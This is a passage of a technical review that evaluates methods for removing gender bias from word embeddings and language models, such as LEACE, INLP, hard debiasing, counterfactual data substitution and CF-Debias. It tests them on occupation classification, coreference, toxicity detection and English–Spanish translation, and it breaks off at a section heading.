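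The proof of the guarantee starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If the loss (the penalty for errors) is a convex function of the output, the group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average output. So when both groups have the same average vector, no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than one that gives the same output every time. This applies to logistic regression, whose loss is convex. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict the person's gender better than chance.

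Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose one group consists of the values −1 and +1, and the other of −3 and +3. Both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the values gives 1 for the first group and 9 for the second, which separates them perfectly. Even a linear rule can do better than chance. Assigning every value above 2 to the second group, and the rest to the first, is right for three of the four values. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly shows that a linear score can remain informative on a ranking-based measure after the averages are equal.

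The averages for women and men can also match overall but differ within every occupation. Suppose that along some direction female nurses average +1 and male nurses −1, while for surgeons the signs are reversed. If there are equal numbers of each, women and men both average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a program given the occupation can still use this direction to predict gender. *Null It Out* warns of this problem, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts overall erasure with a condition imposed within each group.

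Belrose and colleagues did not run the clustering and neighbour tests on word vectors, but Mean Projection enforces the same condition as LEACE, so its scores are a reasonable guide to what LEACE would leave. LEACE's advantage is that it does less damage. In an experiment on parts of speech, with 18 categories, INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's representations and still left some linear information behind, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

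It is possible to replace the linear classifier in INLP with a neural network. *Shielded Representations* (2023) does this by moving each vector along the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. With f(x) for the network's log-odds that a vector belongs to one gender, and ∇f for the gradient, one step is

new x = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

which would make the network undecided if f were a straight line. If f is linear, this is the INLP step. But another network may still find a pattern that this one missed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can protect against nonlinear classifiers in general without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

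### Frequency, names and separate codes

*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the weakness of hard debiasing to word frequency. Frequent and rare words lie in different regions of an embedding, so the difference between "boy" and "girl" partly reflects how common each word is. Doubling the sentences containing "boy" in the training text changed the length of the boy–girl difference by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. The paper's method removes one of the embedding's principal components and then applies hard debiasing. When the 500 most biased words of each gender were clustered, 55.5% were grouped with the correct gender in GloVe vectors, compared with 62.1% after hard debiasing alone. In word2vec, the figures were 52.3% and 74.3%.

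These scores make the method look better than it is, because the same test was used to choose which component to remove. The program tries removing each component in turn, runs the clustering test on the same 1,000 words and picks the one whose removal gives the lowest score, without checking whether it has anything to do with frequency. On WEAT, which wasn't used in the choice, the extra step made almost no difference. The career–family effect size was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. The method did little harm to accuracy on analogies, which fell from 70.8% to 70.4%.

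Counterfactual data substitution changes the text before training by swapping gendered words and names in half of a corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues developed it from an earlier method that added a swapped copy to the original text. One version of that method left "he" unchanged in the copy wherever it referred to a named person. A sentence in which Tom is an executive therefore occurred twice, which strengthened the association between "he" and "executive". Swapping the name as well avoids this. The researchers paired 2,500 male and 2,500 female names from United States records, matching them by how common and how gender-specific they are.

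Substitution weakened the clusters far more than hard debiasing did, but on Gigaword it reduced the career–family effect size only to 1.45, while hard debiasing with added names had reduced it to 0.59. Substitution did not damage legitimate analogies about family relations, and the SimLex-999 score hardly changed (0.385 before, 0.380 after). In practice, the method requires access to the corpus and retraining the vectors, and its results depend on the list of word pairs. For example, pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, and "uterus" has no male counterpart.

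A third approach, disentanglement, re-encodes each vector so that gender has its own part. In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a network, CF-Debias, to turn a 300-number GloVe vector into 5 numbers for gender and 295 for the rest of the meaning. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" must have nearly the same 295 numbers. A second, adversarial network learns to predict the 5 numbers from the 295, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. For a gender-neutral word, the program flips the gender part, decodes the original and flipped versions, and takes the midpoint between them.

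The nonlinear variant of CF-Debias reduced the career–family effect size from 1.61 to 0.67. Shin and colleagues also report that it had the lowest cluster accuracy and neighbour correlation among the methods they compared. However, an adversary's failure to detect an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a new classifier with the same design as the adversary could often still extract an attribute that had seemed protected.

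The table gives the scores after debiasing, with the original values in brackets. The embeddings and word lists differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Words in the right cluster | Neural network's accuracy | Neighbour correlation, occupations | Career–family effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | about 53% (100%) | 85.0% | 0.734 (0.852) | – |
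| Mean Projection | – | 81.6% | 0.745 (0.852) | – |
| Double-Hard Debias, GloVe | 55.5% (100%) | – | – | 1.53 (1.81) |
| Name substitution, Gigaword | about 86% (100%) | – | – | 1.45 (1.74) |
| CF-Debias, nonlinear variant | – | – | – | 0.67 (1.61) |

INLP has the best clustering score but leaves most of the neighbour correlation. Double-Hard Debias scores nearly as well on clustering but leaves a large effect size. Reporting only a method's best result could therefore make the problem look solved.

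### When the sentence needs the gender

Hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE each apply one fixed transformation, regardless of the sentence. Xiao and Li (2026) argue in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that such a transformation cannot distinguish a harmful stereotype from gender that the context requires, as when a noun refers to a particular person.

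The objection is strongest for contextual embeddings, because a static vector contains no information about a particular person. In a contextual embedding, projecting out the gender direction deletes what the pronoun contributed about the person's gender along with the stereotype. How much useful information is lost depends on the model. The loss would be smaller in the Dutch model of Klein and colleagues, because the pronoun often contributed too little to override the stereotype.

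Xiao and Li address a narrower problem. In Spanish and French, nouns for things also have a grammatical gender, and a general gender direction mixes it with stereotypes about people. They estimated a separate direction for grammatical gender from almost 6,000 such nouns in each language, and checked whether pairs like "actor" and "actriz" stayed distinct after it was removed. Using the difference between the masculine and feminine averages worked better than using directions from trained classifiers, much as Haghighatkhah and colleagues had found in English. This method deletes less, but it is still one fixed projection and doesn't adapt to individual sentences.

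### How much to remove

Removing gender completely can't be the only aim, because multiplying every vector by zero would do that and leave nothing to use. Shin and colleagues measured both bias and usefulness. Eighteen people rated analogies from several embeddings for freedom from gender bias and for whether they made sense, with higher scores being better.

| Embedding | Free of bias | Makes sense |
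|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| Subtraction of a gender direction based on names | 0.610 | 0.761 |
| CF-Debias, nonlinear variant | 0.615 | 0.744 |
| CF-Debias, linear variant | 0.644 | 0.683 |

Every debiased embedding made less sense than the original, and the less biased of the two CF-Debias variants made less sense than the other. The loss of sense doesn't depend only on how much bias is removed, since hard debiasing left more bias and made less sense than the three methods below it. Simple subtraction came close to the elaborate network, and the small differences mean little because the standard deviations are above 0.1.

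LEACE minimizes the change to the vectors, but even a small change can remove information a particular task needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines SPLINCE, a variant that keeps the protection against linear classifiers and also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the labels of a chosen task. SPLINCE requires knowing the task in advance, so a developer building one classifier can use it, but someone publishing word vectors for general use cannot.

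## Does a debiased embedding make a fairer classifier?

Debiasing an embedding does not reliably make a classifier fairer. Hard debiasing made a classifier of biographies less fair, made a system that interprets pronouns fairer, and hardly changed a detector of toxic comments. The effect depends largely on whether a system can still learn a link between gender and its task from its own training data. Measurements such as WEAT can predict a system's bias if they use the same words as the task, but only for some tasks.

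### Guessing occupations from biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested the 2016 method on 397,340 short biographies from the web. (Bolukbasi was also the lead author of the 2016 paper.) Each biography has labels for the person's gender (female or male) and occupation (one of 28). A recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, had to predict the occupation from GloVe vectors of 100 numbers each. The vectors stayed fixed during training, so training couldn't put back what debiasing had removed from them.

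The main measure of fairness was the true positive rate gap. The true positive rate for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and the gap is the difference between women and men:

gap = |share of female nurses recognized − share of male nurses recognized|

If the classifier recognizes 85% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones, the gap is 0.15. Prost and colleagues averaged the absolute value of this gap over all occupations, so the result measures how unequally the classifier treats women and men, but not which group it favours.

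They compared four versions of the input: ordinary GloVe vectors, hard-debiased vectors, biographies with gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" deleted, and vectors treated with what they call strong debiasing. Strong debiasing projects the gender direction out of every word, including "she" and "he", and equalizes the gendered pairs. The two words in each pair then get the same vector, because neither has a gender component left.

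They also measured how much information about gender the network's last internal layer contained. After training the network on occupations, they froze it and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each person's gender from that layer.

| Input | Accuracy on occupations | True positive rate gap | Accuracy of the gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
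| Gendered words deleted | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing increased the true positive rate gap by 31% (0.119 / 0.091 = 1.31) and lowered accuracy by about one point. The paper's text gives the increase as 20%, which doesn't match its table but is close to the 19% rise in a secondary measure, the gap in true negative rates (from 0.0031 to 0.0037). Strong debiasing reduced the true positive rate gap by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy.

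The paper gives no margins of error, and some occupations are small. It lists only 136 rappers of the less common gender, which leaves about 20 in the test set, so one more mistake changes that group's true positive rate by about five percentage points. Chance variation like this can't cancel out across occupations, because every gap counts as positive. The difference between 0.070 and 0.069 is therefore too small to interpret, though an increase from 0.091 to 0.119 is harder to attribute to chance.

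### How hard debiasing made gender easier to detect

Prost and colleagues attribute the result to the proportion of neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. They measured each word's projection onto the gender direction in the ordinary vectors and averaged it over each biography. The mean was −0.166 for men and −0.138 for women, where negative values lean male. The biography averages varied so much within both groups that they predicted a person's gender poorly.

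For the neutral words alone, the means were −0.159 and −0.148, a difference of 0.011. If these words are 95% of the text, the gendered words must average about −0.30 in men's biographies and +0.05 in women's, a difference of 0.35. The gendered words separate women from men clearly, but they count for only 5% of the overall average, and variation among the neutral words obscures this difference.

Hard debiasing removes the lean of the neutral words, which was noise, so the only signal left along the gender direction comes from the words that state the person's gender. Equalizing may have made this signal even clearer, since it gives the two words of each pair exactly opposite leans.

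This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The network has an attention layer, which can give more weight to a word like "she" however many neutral words surround it, so the network never depended on a plain average. With ordinary vectors, the probe was already right for 86% of people, and hard debiasing added only two percentage points, a small change to account for a 31% increase in the gap. The network may have relied more on gender because debiasing had removed other useful information. That would also fit the loss of accuracy, but the experiment doesn't test it.

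The probe's accuracy of 0.66 after strong debiasing also needs a suitable baseline. Always guessing the more common gender would be right for 54% of the biographies, but a network that recognizes occupations well necessarily contains some information about gender. By the paper's counts, someone who knew only each person's occupation could guess the gender correctly for about 63%. (The column headings for women and men seem to be swapped, since 91% of the nurses are listed as male, but this doesn't affect the calculation.) Strong debiasing therefore left the network with little information about gender beyond what can be inferred from occupation.

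### Which step of strong debiasing helps

Prost and colleagues also tried the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Projecting the gender direction out of all words, without equalizing, gave a gap of 0.103, higher than with ordinary vectors. Replacing both members of each gendered pair with their average, without projecting, reduced the gap to 0.080. Using both steps reduced it to 0.069.

Projection alone fails because a good part of the difference between "she" and "he" lies outside the gender direction, as the comparison of the ten defining pairs showed. A network that receives all 100 coordinates can use that remaining difference. Giving the two words the same vector prevents the network from distinguishing them. This has much the same effect as deleting them, except that the network can still detect that a pronoun is present, which may be why strong debiasing reduces accuracy less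 than deletion does.

This is a good solution if the task never requires knowing a person's gender, which rules out translation.

About three quarters of the original gap remains even after strong debiasing. Some of that is probably chance, and some may come from the residual bias Gonen and Goldberg warned about, since women's and men's biographies can differ in many words that aren't gendered by definition. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

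Deleting gendered words also worked in a newer type of system. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained a scorer of job candidates on gender-biased ratings, using text representations from a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Removing gendered words from the biographies evened out the numbers of women and men among the top 500 candidates. It also improved the selection of suitable candidates, because using gender had made the scorer worse at finding them. In the biographies used by Prost and colleagues, however, gender helps predict occupation, so a network can lower its training error by using it.

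### Deciding whom a pronoun refers to

Hard debiasing did much better in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the WinoBias test for this task. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. One example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The context shows that "he" is the physician, and replacing "he" with "she" should not change the answer. A sentence is stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender of most workers in the occupation it refers to, according to United States labour statistics, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't.

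Half the sentences, like this one, require knowledge of the world. The others also contain a grammatical cue, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for a neural system on the development half of the data. The first three columns of scores are for the sentences without a grammatical cue.

| Version of the system | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | Gap with grammatical cue |
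|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names anonymized in training | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 16.0 |
| Anonymized, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Anonymized, gender-swapped text added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Anonymized, both measures | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

(In the second row, the paper prints gaps of 21.3 and 16.1, which differ slightly from what its scores give.)

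Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text and using debiased vectors together closed almost the whole gap. A single run on the test half gave similar results (27.2 before, 2.1 after). The system's score on ordinary text fell by about one point, mostly because of the anonymized names.

The system didn't get better at understanding the sentences. On sentences without grammatical cues, its average score across the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions was 62.7 at the start and 63.4 at the end, because losses on the stereotypical sentences nearly cancelled the gains on the anti-stereotypical ones. The original system had been right more often on the stereotypical sentences partly because it guessed from the stereotype, which was correct in that half of the test.

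Debiased vectors alone removed nearly two thirds of the gap in this coreference system but widened the gap in the biography classifier, probably because the two systems learn stereotypes from different sources. Biographies are labelled with occupations, and 91% of the nurses are women, so a network can learn from the labels that "she" suggests a nurse. Coreference training data have no such labels, and their imbalance is more general. Over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The coreference system may therefore get more of the link between "she" and a specific occupation from the vectors.

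Training on gender-swapped text alone reduced the gap slightly more than debiasing the vectors alone. A system can learn to ignore a stereotype in its vectors if the stereotype doesn't help it predict the training data.

Components other than embeddings can also carry the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues tested an older system that relied on lists of how often each noun phrase occurs in male and female contexts. Balancing the counts reduced the system's gap from 9.1 to 0.2.

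WinoBias is deliberately difficult. When the researchers swapped the genders in ordinary news and web text, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because such text usually offers enough other clues. WinoBias can show that a system has a gender bias, but a system that passes it may still have one.

### Bias without gendered words

WinoBias sentences contain "he" or "she", and hard debiasing acts directly on the association between these words and occupations. A test of residual bias therefore has to avoid these pronouns. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* uses "they" instead, in sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." It pairs stereotypically female adjectives with 16 female and 16 male occupations, and compares how often a system correctly identifies who "they" refers to when the answer is a female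 occupation and when it is a male one.

The tested system was newer than the one in the 2018 paper and used both static and contextual embeddings, but only the static ones were debiased. The table gives the gap, in points, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Static vectors | "He" and "she" | With swapped text | "They" | With swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
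| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 2.3 | 7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

Hard debiasing removed three quarters of the gap for "he" and "she" but less than a fifth of the gap for "they". This is the clearest support for Gonen and Goldberg's claim that what the projection leaves behind can affect a working system. With INLP's vectors, the gap for "they" was larger than with ordinary ones, even though INLP did best in the clustering test. RAN, which pushes apart neutral words that are close because of gender, did somewhat better but still left a larger gap than ordinary vectors with swapped training text did.

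The values vary too much to rank the methods. Adding swapped text reduced the gap for "they" from 18.3 to 2.4 with GN-GloVe, but nearly doubled it with hard debiasing. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so some of this may be chance. The unchanged contextual embeddings could also have supplied stereotypes that the static vectors no longer contained.

Results from one system may not carry over to another either. RAN reduced the gap for "he" and "she" from 30.2 to 0.4 in the 2018 system, which had only static vectors, but only from 29.0 to 19.6 in the newer one. Hard debiasing worked better in the newer system, leaving a gap of 7.4 compared with 15.7 in the older one.

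### Little effect on toxic comments

In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) tested debiased vectors in a classifier that detects toxic comments. They measured unfairness by adding the inequality in false alarms across groups to the inequality in missed cases. For gender, this total was 1.27 with the original vectors. It fell by 0.04, or about 3%, after they applied hard debiasing for religion, race and gender in turn. The drop was small because the inequality in false alarms fell by 0.09 while the inequality in missed cases rose by 0.05. For race, the total rose by 0.04.

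### Can WEAT predict a system's bias?

Running WEAT on a set of vectors is much quicker than training a whole system on them and testing it. But WEAT can replace that test only if embeddings with lower WEAT scores produce fairer systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues found no earlier research that had checked this (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2021).

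Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. (2021) trained hundreds of models for coreference resolution in English and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each task they used two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and increased or decreased the bias in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the bias, and removing ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. The second was to adjust the trained vectors with an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words, such as "she" and "housekeeper", further apart or closer together. They then compared each embedding's WEAT effect size with the difference in precision or recall between groups in the finished system.

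No relation held across all the tasks. For coreference, the researchers found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, they found no correlation overall. When they separated the two ways of changing the bias, the correlation with recall was moderately positive for adjusted vectors and moderately negative for edited training text. For gender in Spanish, they found no positive correlation.

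Even the choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision in English was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left hard debiasing and other projection methods out of their study because these methods barely change which words are neighbours. They expected them to improve WEAT scores without making systems fairer.

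#### Matching the words

The correlations may also have been weak because the WEAT lists were about careers and family, mathematics and science, and the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. An embedding can associate "algebra" with men without associating "physician" with them. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiments with words from the test data. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For each setting, they made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

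With matching words, the rank correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText. With the old lists it was between −0.22 and 0.11, so even the positive result for word2vec disappeared. Matching the words helped little for hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 for gender and from −0.23 to 0.24 for race.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ, though they couldn't confirm this explanation. In a WinoBias sentence, the system has to connect a pronoun with an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector's decision depends on more than the associations of single words.

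The high correlation for coreference is also easier to achieve than it may seem, because Katô and Miyao matched the words they *modified*, as well as the words they measured, to the coreference test. In the successful experiments, they changed how close the WinoBias occupations were to male and female words, over a wide range that included exaggerated stereotypes. In the experiments with the old lists, they changed words about mathematics, the arts and so on. The result shows that changing these particular associations changes the system's behaviour, but not that WEAT could pick the fairest of several embeddings that differ in many other ways, such as those produced by different debiasing methods.

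Even if WEAT scores correlate with the F1 gap, a score of zero does not make a system fair. In this experiment, systems using embeddings with a score of zero still had an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points on the scale used above. Hard debiasing, which makes neutral words equally close to "she" and "he", left gaps of a similar size in the WinoBias experiments (7.4, 7.9 and 15.7 points). Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the system.

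### The choice of test data

Even a direct test of a system can mislead, because the result can depend on the balance of women and men in the test set. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used the dataset of biographies to test a classifier based on RoBERTa, a contextual language model. Occupations with more women in the training data had larger gaps in favour of women in the true positive rate, with a correlation of 0.78. When the researchers evened out the numbers of women and men in each occupation of the test set, this correlation barely changed (0.75), but the correlation for precision, the share of predicted nurses who really are nurses, went from 0.71 to between −0.80 and −0.89.

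The sign can change while the classifier stays the same. For example, suppose a test set has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other occupations. The classifier recognizes 80% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones, and wrongly labels 200 women and 50 men from other occupations as nurses.

| Test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
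| Original | 720 / (720 + 200) = 0.78 | 70 / (70 + 50) = 0.58 |
| With only 100 female nurses | 80 / (80 + 200) = 0.29 | 70 / (70 + 50) = 0.58 |

The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70 in both cases, which is one reason to prefer them here. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and more than one measure, because different measures capture different harms.

They also showed that the choice of data affects how well an intrinsic measure predicts an extrinsic one. Their intrinsic measure was how easily gender can be extracted from a model's internal representations. It accounted for 57% of the variation in one extrinsic measure on the same task when measured on the biographies, but 2.5% when measured on WinoBias sentences. This agrees with what Katô and Miyao found for static vectors, which are a different type of model.

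Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that about a third reported only intrinsic measures. Some newer work reports both intrinsic and extrinsic measures. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures stereotypes in a model's language and the difference in true positive rates on the biographies.

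### Associations and decisions in language models

Current language models still associate concepts with gender. *Guilt by Association* (2026) had nine models guess the gender of a person in a short text. Mentioning something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even if the person wasn't actively engaged with it. But an association is most likely to show in a task like guessing someone's gender, and the results don't measure how a model would treat that person.

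Embeddings place career words closer to male names, so a measure of association couldn't have predicted that language models often prefer female candidates in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an audit of 22 language models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. Other studies disagree about which gender the models prefer, and the review suggests that the preference may depend on how the task and the job description are worded.

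Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, directly tested the link between association and unequal treatment, though for social class, not gender. Eight models estimated the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to be high status than common ones, but its applicant scores differed by only 0.01 points on average. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

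Eight models are too few to rule out a real relation. In five of them, the effect on decisions was also so close to zero that there was hardly any unequal treatment to predict. The study still shows that a strong association can exist without a measurable effect on decisions, at least when there is clear evidence of the applicants' merits.

But simple tests may make a model look fairer than it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details to a hiring task, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be highly selective, brought back race and gender bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair. Instructions to avoid bias proved fragile in these conditions, so the paper explores removing directions for race and gender from the model's internal activations. This is closer to strong debiasing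 than to the 2016 method, because it needs no list of words that are allowed to keep their gender.

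## What happens when a translation model is trained from debiased embeddings?

A model translating into Spanish must choose between "amigo" and "amiga" for a friend, so it can't treat "she" and "he" alike, as strong debiasing did for the biographies. Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe are both designed to keep the gender of words like "she" and "he". In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) trained English–Spanish models starting from vectors produced by each method, and reported an improvement of 30 percentage points over a model without pretrained vectors. But that figure covers one name, "Mary", in one sentence pattern, and most of the debiased models did worse on "Mary" than the model without pretrained vectors. Training also kept changing the vectors, so nobody knows how much of the debiasing remained at the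 end.

### Ten models

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà say they were the first to propose debiasing techniques for machine translation. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) had already cited the fall in stereotyped analogies after hard debiasing as a reason to think a similar technique could work for Google Translate.

The researchers trained ten Transformer models on 16.6 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences from sources that included the United Nations, the European Parliament and the web. The baseline learned its word vectors from scratch. The other nine started with 512-dimensional vectors that the researchers had already trained on the same text. Each used ordinary GloVe, hard-debiased GloVe or GN-GloVe vectors in the encoder, the decoder or both.

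For the Spanish vectors, the researchers translated the English word lists by hand and adapted them where a pair did not apply. This is difficult because some neutral English words have gendered Spanish equivalents. "Mechanic", for example, becomes "mecánico" or "mecánica", which differ in gender by definition. If such a pair is missing from the list of gender-specific words, hard debiasing removes part of what distinguishes the two words. "Friend" is also neutral in English, so a translated list could easily lack "amigo" and "amiga", the two words the main test depends on. The paper doesn't specify whether the Spanish list included them.

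On 3,000 sentences of news, the baseline had a BLEU score of 29.78. The other models scored as follows.

| Starting vectors | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 30.21 | 30.24 | 30.62 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 30.16 | 30.09 | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | 29.12 | 30.13 | 30.74 |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report gains of up to one point, which refers to GN-GloVe in both positions (30.74 − 29.78 = 0.96). Ordinary GloVe in both positions gained 0.84, so nearly all of this comes from starting with ready-made vectors. In the other five comparisons, the debiased vectors scored between 0.05 and 1.09 points lower than ordinary GloVe in the same position. Debiasing mostly did little harm to general quality, but there is no sign that it helped. (Hirasawa and Komachi (2019), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings Improves Multimodal Machine Translation*, also report higher BLEU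 scores, but their "debiasing" corrects for words that are near neighbours of too many others and has nothing to do with gender.)

### "Amigo" or "amiga"

To test gender, the researchers wrote sentences of the form "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a …" and filled the gap from a list of occupations, with separate versions for "her", "him", "Mary" and "John". Each version apparently had about a thousand sentences, since a score of 99.9% would be impossible with only a few hundred. The first half of the sentence gives the friend's gender, so a correct translation never requires guessing from the occupation.

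With "him" and "John", every model produced "amigo" at least 99.9% of the time. The table shows how often each produced "amiga" for a woman.

| Starting vectors | Position | "Her" | "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% |
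| Hard-debiased GloVe | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% |

With "her", the baseline was wrong in about two sentences out of a thousand, so there was almost nothing to improve. The 30-point gain was for "Mary", where accuracy rose from 69.5% to 100.0% with hard-debiased vectors in both positions. Ordinary GloVe in both positions had already reached 90.0%, so the debiasing itself added 10 points. Four of the six debiased models, including all three with GN-GloVe, did worse on "Mary" than the baseline.

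"Mary" is probably harder than "her" because "I've known her" becomes "La conozco" in Spanish, which gives the decoder a feminine word before it reaches "friend". "I've known Mary" becomes "Conozco a Mary", which has no such word, so the model has to have learned that Mary is a woman's name. "Mary" is also a poor choice for testing hard debiasing, because "Mary" and "John" are one of the ten pairs that define the gender direction, and the method may affect other names differently.

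Occupational stereotypes also don't explain the extreme scores. A model that relied on them would produce "amiga" for nurses and "amigo" for mechanics, and its score would fall between the extremes. A model that scores 0.0% produces "amigo" even for nurses. It defaults to the masculine regardless of occupation, and it isn't obvious why removing the female bias from "nurse" should change that. The intermediate scores, such as the baseline's 69.5%, could reflect stereotypes, but Escudé Font and Costa-jussà don't break them down by occupation.

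### Can debiasing explain swings of 97 points?

The effect of hard debiasing on the score for "her" depended on where the vectors were used. In the encoder, replacing ordinary GloVe vectors with hard-debiased ones raised the score from 2.6% to 100.0%. In the decoder, it lowered the score from 95.0% to 12.0%, and with vectors in both positions it made no difference. Explanations of these individual results would be unreliable, because the score moved just as far without any debiasing. Putting ordinary GloVe vectors in the encoder reduced it from 99.8% to 2.6%, and adding them to the decoder as well brought it back to 100.0%.

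Repeated training would show how much of this is chance. A neural network starts from partly random values and sees its training data in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà give one figure per setting and mention no repeated runs, probably in part because training took roughly three to five days on four graphics processors. The thousand test sentences make the score of one trained model precise (a score of 69.5% has a standard error of about 1.5 points), but they don't show what a second model with the same settings would score.

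Bias scores can vary between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for their initial training, and measured gender bias in how systems built on them interpret pronouns. The scores averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between seeds, about twice the 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference. This shows that a single run is a poor basis for comparing methods, but it doesn't show that swings of 97 points are normal, because the task is different and the variation is much smaller.

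If the settings caused the swings, hard debiasing helps in the encoder and does serious damage in the decoder. If the swings are mostly chance, the experiment can't show whether hard debiasing helps. Neither reading supports a general claim that debiased vectors make translation fairer. The test is also narrow. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), which instead edits the embeddings of models that are already trained, describes it as "simple synthetic data".

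None of this showed in the BLEU scores. The model with ordinary GloVe embeddings in its encoder translated almost every female friend as male, yet scored 0.43 points above the baseline.

### The friend and her occupation

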